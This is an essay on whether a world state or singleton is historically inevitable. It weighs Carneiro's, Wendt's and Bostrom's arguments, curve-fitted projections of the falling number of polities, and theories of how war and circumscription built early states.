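# Is a world state or singleton historically inevitable?

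## What a world state and a singleton are, and what "inevitable" can mean

Political units have become far fewer and far larger over the last three or four thousand years, and several thinkers have concluded that this process naturally ends with all of humanity under one government, or at least under one highest decision-maker. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro, in a 2005 lecture, *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, put the number of independent political units at about half a million in 1500 BC and 193 in his own day, and thought the trend would end in the political unification of the world. The international relations theorist Alexander Wendt argued in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003) that people and groups will keep struggling for recognition as independent subjects with rights until a world state guarantees it to all of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *What is a Singleton?*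 (2005), thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a "singleton", his word for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level.

These three arguments don't support quite the same conclusion. Carneiro counted political units of every kind, Wendt meant a state in a fairly strict sense, and Bostrom's category includes things that nobody would call a government. The three also differ in which claims they are sure of and how sure they are.

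### Polity, state and anarchy

A *polity* is any politically independent group, from a self-governing village to an empire. In the 1950s Carneiro did fieldwork among the Kuikuru of central Brazil, who lived in a single village of about 145 people and answered to nobody outside it. The Inca empire had about ten million inhabitants. Each counts as one polity, so a count of polities does not reflect their size.

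A *state* is something narrower. Wendt follows the German sociologist Max Weber in defining it as an organization with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organized violence in a society. "Monopoly" means that the people who control this violence act as a team and cannot decide on its use independently. "Legitimate" means that those who live under the power accept it as rightful. Their reasons can vary widely, and Wendt allows that monarchies, communist states and even charismatic dictatorships could qualify. An armed gang that holds a district by fear alone is not a state under this definition, and neither is a despotic empire that rests only on coercion.

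In international relations, *anarchy* means only that no authority stands above the states. States under anarchy can still trade, keep treaties and stay at peace for generations, but nobody has the right and the power to make them do so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006), theorists of the "English school" hold that states already follow enforceable norms without a central authority, and so regard a world government as unnecessary and possibly dangerous.

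### What would count as a world state

A *world state* is a state whose monopoly on legitimate organized violence covers the whole Earth. Wendt thinks it would require three changes. The first is a universal security community, in which states expect to settle their disputes peacefully and no longer routinely see one another as physical threats. The second is universal collective security, so that when some state attacks anyway (Wendt calls this "crime"), the others act as if a threat to one were a threat to all. The third is a universal supranational authority, a procedure for making decisions about organized violence that world society accepts as legitimate and that binds everyone.

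Binding authority is the most demanding part, because it requires states to give up their sovereignty over security and accept an enforceable duty to help a victim. Without it, they could decide each time whether to help.

Countries in a world state in this sense could keep their own culture, economy and local politics. They could even keep their armies, since the world authority might subcontract enforcement to national forces, perhaps along the lines of NATO. Wendt does not require a world president either, since broad deliberation would be enough if it produced binding decisions. He said that the European Union was already not far from meeting the requirements on a regional scale, and that a "completed" EU spread over the globe would be a world state.

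That seems generous. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), an essay in *Ethics & International Affairs*, pointed out that the EU's member states still made their own decisions on security and defence, and that the EU could do nothing about Britain's part in the Iraq war. The definition is about control over organized violence, so a "completed" EU would need a power it did not have then.

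Wendt chose the strict definition on purpose. If it didn't require a monopoly of force, one could argue that bodies such as the United Nations, the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund already amount to a world state, or soon will. The thesis would then be easy to defend but not very interesting.

### What would count as a singleton

Bostrom defines a singleton as an agency that can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The definition does not mention legitimacy or require that the agency consist of people.

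A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a world dictatorship that its subjects loathed, though the dictatorship would fail Weber's test of legitimacy. A superintelligent machine could also be one if it were so powerful that nobody could threaten it or thwart its plans. Such a machine might enforce only a few background conditions, such as security, and interfere so little in daily life that the inhabitants hardly noticed it. Bostrom also imagines a moral code whose followers must favour one another. Once enough people had adopted it, the holdouts would gain by joining. If the code were detailed enough to coordinate all of world society, he would count the result as a singleton, though that stretches the word "agency" a long way. He uses one term for such different things because all of them could solve global coordination problems, in which everybody would gain from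 acting together but nobody can rely on the others to do it.

A world state also need not be a singleton. On Bostrom's account, a government of the whole Earth would not be one if there were independent space colonies or alien civilizations within reach. Wendt accepts that a world state might face secessions and could even fall apart for a time, and an authority that can fall apart lacks a singleton's power to prevent every threat to its supremacy. Bostrom calls world government "only one type of singleton among many", but by his own definition a world government would qualify only if it were strong enough to stay supreme and had no rivals nearby.

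A forecast of a singleton is easier to satisfy than a forecast of a world state in that many more arrangements would count as one. It is harder to satisfy in that the arrangement must be able to defend itself against every threat.

### Four claims behind one word

Carneiro claims that a past trend will continue. In the lecture he said that the number of polities had been falling "almost irresistibly", and in an interview published with it he simply called the trend towards a world state irresistible. But when the interviewer asked how long a world state would take, he said that if it happens, it will take hundreds of years, maybe thousands. He used "irresistible" for the trend so far, and his forecast extrapolates from it. Others who extrapolate the trend hedge more openly. *Upward Sweeps in The Historical Evolution* (2005), a conference paper on the growth of states, says the trend will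 "probably eventually" produce a single world state. *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, a book chapter from 2024, projects a single state by about the year 4600 but warns that "projections are not predictions".

Wendt argues for a stronger kind of inevitability than extrapolation can support. An extrapolation assumes that the conditions behind a past regularity will last, and since nobody can guarantee that, no extrapolated future is inevitable. He raises this objection against liberal theories of progress, but it applies equally to Carneiro's line. His own claim is that every path leads to the same end state, although history may stall or run backwards and the timing is open. He guesses that a world state will emerge within 100 years, but says his argument does not depend on that guess. He denies that a world of separate sovereign states could ever become permanently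 stable. He compares this kind of process to the growth of an embryo into an adult: a kitten does not try to become a cat, but it will become one unless disease or death intervenes.

Some kittens die before they grow up, and a war could likewise end civilization before a world state formed. "Every path" therefore has to mean every path along which the system survives.

Bostrom claimed much less. He called it an open question whether a singleton will form and gave "more likely true than not" as his own opinion. Read literally, that means any probability above one half, with no date, and "inevitable" is the wrong word for it. One of his reasons is a long trend towards higher levels of social organization, so he and Carneiro draw different conclusions from some of the same history.

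The remaining claim is that humanity must unify to survive. Around 1960 the American realists Reinhold Niebuhr and Hans Morgenthau both concluded that nuclear weapons had made a world state logically necessary. According to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, they could not explain how to create one when the United States and the Soviet Union would never agree to it. Bostrom more cautiously suggests that some dangers, including arms races with future weapons, may be unsolvable while many independent agencies exist at the top level.

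This is a claim about what is needed, and what is needed does not always happen. Every state may want the danger gone and still prefer that the others disarm first. Wendt himself objects to arguments from security alone on the grounds that submitting to a common power might be rational for all states together without being rational for any one of them. According to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, the political theorist Daniel Deudney believed that anarchy among states would sooner or later bring a nuclear war, but he denied that a world government was inevitable because states might choose to put up with the anarchy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he has more recently rejected the top-down world state altogether in favour of a federal system of mutual restraints, so even people who agree about the danger can disagree about what is needed.

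A need supports a forecast only if there is some reason to think that people will meet it. Bostrom's reason is that support for a singleton could grow as the dangers become more visible, and that a catastrophe could speed this up. With that reason added, the argument is about how probable a singleton is.

### Where the idea came from

Proposals for a single political authority over humankind are ancient. For a long time they mostly argued that such an authority was needed, as Dante did in the early fourteenth century when he claimed that only a universal monarch could judge disputes between rulers of equal rank. The idea that history might be heading toward one owes more to Kant and Hegel, though both stopped short of a world state. In 1784 Kant described a federation of peoples with a "united power" as the "inevitable outcome" of history. By 1795, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of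 Philosophy, he held that reason demanded an international state embracing all peoples but that present conditions ruled it out, and he settled for a voluntary federation whose members stayed sovereign. He feared that a universal monarchy would turn into a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. Hegel, on Wendt's reading, expected history to end in many nation-states that could still legitimately wage war on one another. Wendt borrows Hegel's idea of a struggle for recognition and argues that neither philosopher foresaw how destructive weapons would become.

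Practical support for world government has come in waves that followed wars. Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations, the two most ambitious attempts so far at limited forms of world government, each grew directly out of a world war. After Hiroshima, Albert Einstein called for a world government with sole control of offensive weapons, and campaigners founded the United World Federalists in 1947. As late as 1950, *Reader's Digest* was serializing a book by the world-government advocate Emery Reves while a US Senate subcommittee considered motions in favour of world federalism. Support then faded quickly. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* dates the start of the decline to late 1946, when the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic weapons failed, and the Cold War completed it. Scholarly interest returned only after the Cold War, and Wendt and Bostrom are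 both part of that revival.

### What would count as evidence

The evidence for or against a claim about a trend is a count of polities over time. A fall that levelled off permanently above one would refute the forecast, but a single century that went against the trend would not. Decolonization increased the number of states in the twentieth century, but *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* finds wide variation around the average trend, and notes that the number and size of states have often changed thoroughly within a hundred years. This variation also makes the trend a poor guide to the next hundred years.

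Wendt's claim is harder to test because he allows for reversals in advance. He proposes looking at the history of the international system so far, at how existing states formed within their own regions, and at computer simulations, but he concedes that none of this may be decisive for people still inside the process. A long record of small units merging into larger ones would not show that a world state is inevitable, because we would see the same record if the pull towards union were merely strong. An arrangement in which many sovereign states could go on indefinitely, with nothing in it pushing them to unite, would seriously damage the thesis.

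Wendt's critics have tended to attack the form of his argument. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, replied that human free will and social construction have power over almost everything except death, including a coming world state. E-International Relations' *The Paradox of Path Dependence* argues from institutions. Political scientists call a process path dependent when earlier choices shape which later ones remain open. If institutions develop this way, where they end up depends on the route they took.

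Bostrom set no deadline, so nothing that happens in the next few decades could refute his claim, though many events could make a singleton more or less likely. He lists better surveillance and artificial intelligence among the technologies that might make a singleton easier to form, and cryptography as one that might make centralized kinds harder to form, so it matters which of these develops faster.

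Whether humanity needs to unite depends on how well separate states handle shared dangers. Every decade without a nuclear war is some evidence that they can manage. The Cuban missile crisis is evidence that they can't, or at least not reliably, because the two superpowers came close to nuclear war over an issue that *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* judges to have been relatively small and not to have affected the basic security of either. Deterrence also has to keep working for as long as states keep nuclear weapons, and a few decades of success are weak evidence that it will work for centuries. Even if separate states could not manage these dangers, and therefore needed to unite, they might still fail to do so until it was too late.

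## Counting independent polities and projecting the count down to one

Carneiro's forecast needs two counts of polities, one from the distant past and one from today, and a rule for extending the trend between them into the future. The modern count is fairly easy, but the ancient one is harder because most polities of the second millennium BC were villages that left no records.

### How many polities there once were

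In his 2005 lecture, Carneiro said there were half a million polities in 1500 BC, which he thought was the most that have ever existed at one time. Wendt, citing a chapter that Carneiro published in 1978, gives 600,000 in 1000 BC. *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (Taagepera 1997) cites the same chapter for a rise, along with world population, from fewer than 200,000 polities around 9000 BC to a peak of 600,000 around 1000 BC, so Wendt quoted the chapter correctly. Carneiro gave his lecture without notes, 27 years after the chapter, and introduced the number with "I once estimated". He was probably recalling his old estimate loosely, so 600,000 in 1000 BC is the better figure to cite.

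He did not tell his audience how he had made the estimate. For villages that left no records, the obvious method is to divide a guess at the world's population or usable land by a guess at the size of a typical unit. Taagepera does this for about 3200 BC. He supposes that hunters, families, tribes and villages each controlled around 100 square kilometres, which a person can walk across in two hours. The world's dry land outside Antarctica has room for 1.3 million such territories, and a population of about 14 million would put some ten people in each. If the typical group instead had 100 members and 1,000 square kilometres, there would be about a tenth as many groups, or roughly 100,000. Taagepera thinks groups that large are unlikely, but they are hard to rule out.

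The same kind of arithmetic gives a rough check on Carneiro's figures. Taagepera uses world populations of 14 million for 3200 BC and 220 million for AD 800. Steady growth between those dates would give about 45 million people in 1500 BC and 64 million in 1000 BC. Half a million polities in 1500 BC would then have averaged 90 people each, and 600,000 in 1000 BC a little over 100, compared with 145 in the Kuikuru village. Large states would have left even fewer people for the other polities, and Egypt had about a million people when it was still two kingdoms. Carneiro's figures are possible if much of humanity lived in bands and hamlets, but they seem high if most polities were villages like the Kuikuru's.

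### Running the count down to one

Suppose the number of independent polities falls by the same proportion in every period. Going from 500,000 in 1500 BC to 193 in 2005 takes 11.3 halvings in about 3,500 years, or one every 309 years. At that rate, another 7.6 halvings would bring the number down to one near AD 4350. If the starting point is instead 600,000 in 1000 BC, the number halves every 259 years and reaches one near AD 3970.

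The small discrepancy between the chapter and the lecture moves the projected date by almost four centuries. Larger errors are quite possible and would move it further. If there were 50,000 polities in 1500 BC, the date is about AD 5320, and if there were five million, it is about AD 3820.

None of these dates is close to the one Carneiro published. *World State Formation* (Chase-Dunn, 1990) reports that the 1978 chapter forecast a world state almost certainly within the next thousand years and most probably by about AD 2300, extrapolating from the last two thousand years. A constant rate of decline does not give 2300. To fall from 193 states in 2005 to one in 2300, the count would have to halve every 39 years, about eight times as fast as its long-run average. If it had always fallen at that rate, there would still have been half a million polities in the 1560s.

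A straight-line projection fails in the other direction. If it starts from half a million polities in 1500 BC and loses the same number each year, about 143, it would have reached one in 2006.

The remaining option is a curve on which the proportional rate of decline speeds up, and there is some reason to use one. The count is neither rising nor falling at its peak, so the rate of decline has to start at zero and grow, rather than stay constant from the peak onwards. If the rate grows in proportion to the time since the peak, the count reaches one around 2865 on the chapter's figures and around 3030 on the lecture's. These dates are much earlier than 3970 and 4350, but still more than five centuries after Carneiro's published date of 2300. For the count to reach one by then, the decline would have to speed up even more sharply, but the number of states rose in the twentieth century.

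In 2005, Carneiro guessed that a world state would take hundreds or maybe thousands of years to form. That range includes 2300 but no longer makes a world state nearly certain within a millennium, and it fits his own counts much better.

What the count measures is a bigger problem for the projection than the choice of curve. In Carneiro's account, villages kept growing and splitting, which added polities, but larger units absorbed villages, mostly by conquest, faster than new ones appeared. Most of the half million polities were villages, so the fall to 193 mostly reflects states and chiefdoms absorbing villages. That process is nearly finished, because almost every village on Earth now lies inside some state. The count is therefore weak evidence about whether states will go on to absorb each other.

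One reply is that the process works the same way at every level. In *Fission, Fusion and Quantisation in Global Political Evolution*, Widdowson notes that the typical sizes of political units increase in roughly equal steps on a logarithmic scale. We would expect this if about as many villages fused into each chiefdom as chiefdoms into each simple state, and so on upwards. Conflict and submission to a higher authority might then operate among states much as they once did among villages. Widdowson calls the model a sketch, and regular spacing between the existing steps does not show that there is another step above them. But if the model is right, the disappearance of the villages is more relevant to the future of states than it seems.

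### Weighting states by size

A different way of counting avoids the villages almost completely. The *effective number of states*, which political scientists first used for political parties, gives each state a weight according to its size. Take each state's share of the world's land or people, square it, add up the squares, and divide one by the total:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Three states with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have squares of 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.38, so the effective number is 1/0.38, or 2.63. If the smallest state breaks into twenty equal pieces, the ordinary count rises from 3 to 22, but the effective number rises only from 2.63 to 2.92.

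The effective number is especially useful for ancient history, where we know least about the small polities. Taagepera gives the example of a system where we know only that the two largest members hold 53 and 17 percent. If two members of equal size share the remaining 30 percent, the effective number is 2.82. If countless tiny ones share it, the number is 3.23. The true value has to lie between those two figures, so missing data on the small members makes little difference. For 1995, when there were about 200 states, he gets an effective number of 24 by area and 15 by population.

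He then fits a constant rate of decline to each series. With t as the year AD, the two best-fitting curves are:

By area: N = 1300 × e^(−0.0019t)

By population: N = 31 × e^(−0.0008t)

The curve for the number of polities by area halves about every 365 years and reaches one around AD 3800, and the curve for the number by population halves about every 870 years and reaches one around 4300. Taagepera also has a theoretical reason to expect the two numbers to be linked. Large states tend to form where people are, so population should be less fragmented than land, and the number by population should lie between one and the number by area. With nothing more to go on, he takes the geometric mean of those limits, which is the square root of the number by area. If that relation holds exactly, both numbers must reach one in the same year. Curves close to the best fits satisfy it and reach one in 3982.

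The area curve fits well. All his historical values lie within a factor of ten of it, which is good for a quantity that has fallen from around a million to 24. The same band shows how uncertain the projected date is. Its lower edge reaches one around 2600, so he concludes that a world state is highly unlikely, even briefly, before then. The upper edge reaches one around 5000 by the same calculation. He reads the 3800 date as a 50 percent chance that the world is a single polity at that time, which is a much weaker claim than that it will be one from then on.

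The population series gives much less support to the expectation of unification. Taagepera reports that the effective number of polities by population fell until about AD 100 and has been essentially stationary since. It reached about 5 around AD 100, was back at about 5 after 1800, and then climbed to 15 by 1995. His curve gives about 6 for 1995, so by this measure the world was more than twice as fragmented as the trend implied. The curve still slopes downwards because it averages a steep early fall with nineteen centuries of little net change.

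China accounts for a large part of this. In 1800 it had 37 percent of the world's people, which kept the effective number below 7.3 no matter how finely everyone else was divided. By 1995 its share had dropped to 21 percent, which raised that ceiling to about 23. The share fell because the rest of the world's population grew faster, not because China broke up.

For forecasting a world government, the population series is more relevant than the area series, since an empire that annexes a desert has not united many people. But the population figures are less reliable, because they combine uncertain borders with uncertain estimates of how many people lived inside them.

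Taagepera returned to the question with Miroslav Nemčok in *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, where the two projected dates are further apart than before. The chapter's trends point to a single state around 3700 by area and around 5000 by population. The overall estimate of 4600 also uses the area and population of the largest state at each time. The square-root rule still holds as a tendency, but the 1,300-year gap is hard to reconcile with a strict version in which both numbers reach one at the same time.

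### Other data and other curves

The idea of fitting a curve to the growth of empires predates these projections. In *Size and Duration of Empires*, Taagepera (1978) credits Hart, who suggested in 1931 and again in 1945 that the area of successive record-breaking land empires follows a logistic curve, an S shape that rises slowly at first, then faster, and finally flattens as it approaches a ceiling.

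In his early work, Taagepera fitted a logistic curve to the combined area of the three largest empires at each date. He used only the peaks, because he thought a peak shows what political organization could achieve at the time, while the troughs are more or less accidental. He set the ceiling at 133 million square kilometres, the Earth's dry land without Antarctica. On this curve, the three largest states would hold about 75 percent of that land in AD 3000. A single state would come later still and, strictly, might never come, because a logistic curve approaches its ceiling without reaching it.

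He also considered a constant rate of growth. If the rate fitted to the peaks from 3000 BC to AD 100 had continued, the largest empires would cover more than all the land on Earth by 2200. A forecast made in Roman times from that curve would have been far too confident.

Taagepera's 1997 article includes two other early forecasts. In 1973 Marano assumed that the area of the largest empire grows at a constant rate, and projected that it would fill the Earth's dry land by about 3500. In 1967 Naroll, after studying historical empires, gave even odds of a world state by 2200. He assumed that there would always be at least one state as large as the Soviet Union, and saw no reason to expect the Soviet Union itself to break up, though it did 24 years later. Taagepera remarks that one might have said the same about the British Empire seventy years before.

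In *Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data* (2004), Peregrine, Ember and Ember projected the level of political integration rather than the number of polities. They used a coded level of integration for each of the 289 cases in the *Outline of Archaeological Traditions*, a list that the Human Relations Area Files drew up for comparing prehistoric societies. They found that integration had increased along a quadratic curve over the past 12,000 years. Extending the curve, they concluded that a world state is likely to emerge by AD 5000. They acknowledged possible problems with both the method and the theory but thought the projection reasonable.

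The 12,000-year record is an advantage because it is the longest anyone has used. But it tracks integration on a coded scale instead of counting states, so no point on the scale naturally corresponds to a single state. Someone has to choose which value means "world state", and the projected date depends on that choice as well as on the curve.

| Forecast | What it extends | Curve | Date of a single state |
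|---|---|---|---|
| Naroll, 1967 | Sizes of historical empires | Assumes the largest state never shrinks below the Soviet Union | Even odds by 2200 |
| Marano, 1973 | Area of the largest empire | Constant rate of growth | About 3500 |
| Carneiro, 1978 | Number of polities | Trend of the last 2,000 years | Most probably by about 2300 |
| Taagepera, 1978 | Area of the three largest empires | Logistic | Well after 3000 |
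| Taagepera, 1997 | Effective number of states | Constant rate of decline | 3800 by area, 4300 by population |
| Peregrine and colleagues, 2004 | Political integration in 289 traditions | Quadratic | By 5000 |
| *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, 2024 | Effective number of states | Constant rate of decline | 3700 by area, 5000 by population |
| Carneiro's counts, worked above | Number of polities | Constant rate of decline | 3970 or 4350 |

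The forecast dates run from 2200 to 5000. The forecasts that fall around 4000 are not independent, because several come from Taagepera, all describe the same history, and most assume a constant rate. They do agree that polities have become fewer and larger, and there is little doubt about that. The two earliest dates, 2200 and 2300, look the weakest. Naroll's rested on an assumption that has since failed, and Carneiro's does not follow from a constant rate of decline in his own counts.

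### What counts as one polity

All these numbers depend on decisions about where one polity ends and the next begins. Taagepera doubts that any definition could fit all five thousand years, so he defines polities as the differently coloured patches in historical atlases. He defends this choice because historians largely agree about the patches, and because relying on the atlases makes it harder for him to bend the data towards his model.

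But the atlases also require judgments about what counts as one state. Taagepera favors the larger or more durable unit in doubtful cases, so he counts France under its early Capetian kings as one state, though it could also be seen as a collection of duchies and counties whose rulers could conquer England on their own account. He dates a conquest from the first uninterrupted payment of tribute, even if real control came much later. He includes the princely states of British India in the British total but leaves the communist countries of Eastern Europe out of the Soviet one because they formally remained separate members of the international community. Other sensible choices would give a different curve.

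Carneiro's comparison has a worse version of this problem, because he applies different standards at the two ends of his line. A village in 1500 BC counts as independent if nobody outside it gives it orders, while a country in 2005 counts as a single unit if other countries recognize it. In the interview published with the lecture, Carneiro said that warlords still ruled territories in rural Afghanistan and that Iraq was really three separate states. Applying the village standard to the modern world would raise the count above 193, though nobody knows by how much. If it were 1,000, the constant-rate projection from 1500 BC would reach one around AD 5900 instead of 4350.

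The archaeological data raise the same difficulty because their unit is the tradition, a way of life that a group of populations shared across some region and period. A tradition can contain hundreds of polities or be one of several ruled by a single empire. A rise in the integration of traditions is good evidence that political organization became more complex, but weaker evidence about how many independent polities there were.

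The count also depends on the area it covers. Taagepera treats the whole Earth as one system from 3000 BC onwards, although the Americas and Australia had almost no contact with the rest of the world for most of that time. He argues that the model would fit poorly if this simplification were badly wrong, and that it fits well. That isn't fully convincing, since a curve can fit for other reasons. When European empires took over the Americas, the effective number for the world fell because two separate systems had joined, which is different from one state absorbing its long-standing rivals and can't happen again because no separate systems remain.

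"Unification" is as hard to define as "polity". Military, financial and religious power need not unify together or at the same pace. Countries could share a single financial authority while keeping independent armies, or a single military command while keeping separate legal systems. How one describes the twentieth century depends heavily on which kind of unification one means. In *Is Political Evolution Over?*, Graber (2015) found that the average population of nations increased only modestly during the century, and considered two interpretations: either growth in the size of polities stalled and will resume by force, or it continued in a new form, voluntary federation, through the League of Nations and the United Nations.

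Even if the count fell to one, the result might not be a world state in Wendt's sense, because an empire that ruled the planet by terror alone would not meet his requirement of legitimacy.

### Whether the count has to end at one

A constant-rate curve keeps falling below one. Carneiro's line gives half a polity 309 years after 4350. Taagepera's area curve gives about a tenth of a state in AD 5000, although the effective number, by definition, can never be less than one. The actual count must therefore depart from the curve at some point. The forecasters assume that this happens exactly when the count reaches one, but it could just as well happen at ten.

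The historical counts are too imprecise to distinguish between these possibilities. Suppose the number of polities is falling towards a permanent floor of ten great powers that never merge, and only the excess above ten shrinks at a constant rate. This curve also passes exactly through Carneiro's 500,000 in 1500 BC and 193 in 2005, with the excess halving every 307 years. In AD 1 it gives about 16,900 polities, while the original curve, which ends in a world state, gives about 17,300. The ancient evidence is too rough to reveal a 2 percent difference, since Taagepera's guesses for an earlier period differ by a factor of ten.

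The number of polities may stop falling before it reaches one. Taagepera points out that empires usually set size records by taking nominal control of nearly empty land, such as the steppe for the Mongols and the Australian desert and Canadian tundra for the British. States have now divided up almost all of that land, so he says any further record will have to come from gaining other states' territory, through conquest or a more or less voluntary merger.

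He also thinks there is limited room for the world to fragment. If Russia lost all its non-Russian republics, Quebec left Canada, Tibet became independent, and Kashmir and the Sikh region left India, the effective number by area would still be below 30. To make the world as fragmented as it was in 1500, the United States, Brazil, Australia and the core areas of Canada, Russia and China would all have to break into several pieces. If both arguments are right, the world could stay roughly as concentrated as it is for a long time. Taagepera himself says he is not at all convinced that the present level of concentration will last, and he mentions peaceful consolidation in Western Europe as a force that might raise it.

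The philosopher Karl Popper's distinction between laws and trends applies to all of these projections. A law describes what will happen whenever certain conditions hold, while a trend is a fact about one stretch of history and continues only as long as the conditions behind it do. Wendt's objection to extrapolation is much the same. The fall in the number of polities is a trend, and at least two of the conditions behind it have largely gone, since there are hardly any independent villages left to absorb and hardly any unclaimed land left to annex. Other conditions have become more favourable. Taagepera observed in 1978 that even small powers could strike anywhere in the world in less time than a pharaoh needed to get a message to his border guards. A curve fitted to the total number of polities can't weigh these changes against each other, as a forecast would have to.

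Most of the people who have worked on these projections have reservations about them. Chase-Dunn accepts Carneiro's broad description of the past but faults the smooth curve, because empires grew in jumps with collapses in between. He adds that the forecast assumes humanity won't destroy itself with nuclear weapons first. Taagepera recommends looking at all the history we have and extrapolating "very skeptically". He considers every such extrapolation highly speculative until someone quantifies the mechanisms that produce the trend, which he wrote in 1997 had yet to be done.

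## War as a builder of larger states, before and after nuclear weapons

Carneiro counted the falling number of polities and attributed the decline to war. In his account, groups fought, the losers came under the winners' rule, and the enlarged group went on to fight others of its own size. We can test this explanation in a way that we can't test a fitted curve, by asking whether the same process could still work on the last few great powers.

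### From villages to states

The theory began with Carneiro's observation that farming, though perhaps necessary for a state, clearly wasn't enough to produce one. When he first went to Brazil in 1953, the usual account of the state was what he later called the "automatic" theory. Agriculture produced a surplus of food, which freed some people to become potters, weavers and priests, and a state somehow followed. But he found that the Kuikuru got more from their gardens, for the same land or labour, than the Inca got from their fields. The Kuikuru nevertheless lived in one independent village, while the Inca had an empire.

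War alone wasn't enough to create states, since Amazonian villages fought often without forming them. Carneiro concluded that the deciding factor was whether the losers could get away. Villages there split when they reached a certain size, and the forest was large enough for the new villages to keep their distance. A village that lost a war could move, clear another patch of forest and live about as well as before.

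On the coast of Peru, several dozen short rivers run from the Andes to the Pacific through desert. The fertile land along each river is surrounded by mountains, sea, and desert on both sides. At first, a village that lost a war could move elsewhere in the valley. Once villages had filled the valley, a defeated village had nowhere to go, so it stayed and submitted to the victor.

The result was a *chiefdom*, a group of villages under a permanent paramount chief. As the population kept growing, chiefdoms fought each other for land. The stronger ones absorbed the weaker until, in some valleys, a single kingdom ruled everything between the mountains and the sea. Carneiro called this kind of confinement *environmental circumscription*. He found it in most of the places where early states arose, including the valleys of the Nile and the Indus, the Valley of Mexico, and the land where the Wei River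 joins the Yellow River.

Carneiro (2012), in *The Circumscription Theory*, compared circumscription to the sealed lid of a pressure cooker, because it speeds up the formation of states but isn't required for it. People without deserts or mountains around them can still be confined by their neighbours, which he called *social circumscription*. This tends to happen where good soil or fishing attracts a dense population. Some villages near the edge escape, so the pressure builds more slowly, and he thought this was why states came later to Western Europe and the Congo than to Egypt.

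Conquering other chiefdoms was easier than keeping them. A chief who conquered other chiefs usually left them in office because that was convenient, and they broke away when they could. When a Spanish expedition reached Coosa, a large chiefdom in what is now Georgia, around 1560, one of its subject chiefdoms had stopped paying tribute, and Coosa's chief asked the Spaniards to help him regain control of it. Powhatan, who ruled 163 villages in Virginia when the English arrived, had replaced his subordinate chiefs with his own brothers and sons. States went further and replaced relatives with officials.

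Carneiro counts a polity as a state when it covers many communities and its central government can draft people, collect taxes and enforce laws. He rejected Weber's definition partly because several Anglo-Saxon kingdoms let people avenge certain offences themselves. A world state in Carneiro's sense could therefore allow some private violence, which a world state in Wendt's sense could not.

By 2012 Carneiro had changed his mind about how most chiefdoms began. He had once supposed that the strongest village conquered its neighbours one after another. He now thought it more likely that villages formed an alliance under a temporary war leader, whom he called a *pendragon* after the war chiefs of medieval Wales. Such a leader had the power of life and death over his warriors during the fighting and normally gave it up afterwards. Where wars became frequent, the leader had more chances to use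 this power, and the warriors who had done well under him became personally loyal, until eventually he refused to give it up. Carneiro says sources on northern Venezuela and Guyana in the sixteenth century document this sequence.

The revision matters for a world state. In the new version, allied villages lose their independence to a commander they had accepted for a different purpose, without being conquered or deciding to give it up. But such an alliance needs an outside enemy. Half the world's powers might become one state while facing the other half, but an alliance of all the powers would have no such enemy.

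### Tests of the theory

Zinkina, Korotayev and Andreev (2016), in *Circumscription Theory of the Origins of the State*, thought Carneiro's original model had a hidden assumption that every community wants to rule its neighbours. To test it, they used existing cross-cultural databases to compare the number of administrative levels above the local community in 166 societies with each society's aims in going to war.

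| Levels above the community | Societies | Fought to subjugate people or territory | Fought for land to use | Fought for plunder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent communities) | 72 | 1% | 18% | 58% |
| 1 (simple chiefdoms) | 43 | 12% | 44% | 72% |
| 2 (complex chiefdoms) | 22 | 41% | 36% | 86% |
| 3 (states) | 18 | 61% | 39% | 44% |
| 4 (complex states) | 11 | 82% | 27% | 27% |

Only one of the 72 independent communities fought to subjugate others, compared with nine of the eleven most complex states. Zinkina and colleagues concluded that wars of conquest look more like a result of chiefdoms and states than their cause.

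The first row is weaker evidence for this than it seems. A village that subdued its neighbours would count as a chiefdom and appear in the second row, so the table would show few conquering villages even if conquest had created every chiefdom. The second row is a bigger problem for the original theory, because only five of the 43 simple chiefdoms fought to subjugate anyone. The others might have formed by conquest and then stopped conquering, but it would be odd if so many had. Carneiro's newer account, based on war leaders, fits these figures better. Zinkina and colleagues welcomed it, though they thought it would work just as well without circumscription.

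The last two rows are the relevant ones for forecasting a world state. Large states would carry out any final unification, and they have commonly fought to rule other people, whatever produced the first chiefdoms.

Zinkina and colleagues also doubted the contrast between Amazonia and Peru. Epidemics from the Old World and colonial wars had killed much of Amazonia's population long before Carneiro arrived, so a defeated village in earlier times may not have had the empty forest he saw to flee into. They argued that terrain or neighbours hemmed in almost every group in the preindustrial world. If they are right, confinement was too common to explain why states arose in so few places.

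The New Guinea Highlands are their main example. People have farmed there for five or six thousand years, in dense settlements surrounded by mountains and other groups, and they fought intensely. Yet no chiefdom seems to have appeared before the modern state of Papua New Guinea was formed in 1975. Carneiro's own description of the Mae Enga, a Highland people, suggests one reason. They drove defeated enemies out and took their land, but did not make them subjects. Conquest creates a larger polity only if the victors want subjects and know how to get work or tribute out of them.

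*From Chiefdom to State* (Chacon, Willer and colleagues, 2015) adds the example of the Apa Tani valley in northeastern India, where mountains enclose a dense population but the villages stayed independent. Population pressure and circumscription can therefore both be present without producing a state. The paper also cites archaeological findings that the valleys of the Nile, the Tigris and Euphrates, and the Yiluo in China were not overpopulated even after states arose there, so a state can form without population pressure.

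Chacon and colleagues keep war and circumscription in their theory but replace population pressure with rivalry over rank. In many chiefdoms, a person's rank depends on closeness to the senior line of descent. Each new generation in that line lowers everyone else's rank, which gives more people a reason to leave or revolt. A chief can hold such a society together by fighting outsiders, which gives commoners something to fear and ambitious warriors a way to rise. The discontented leave if there is free land; otherwise, the chiefdoms fight until some of them absorb others and develop an administration.

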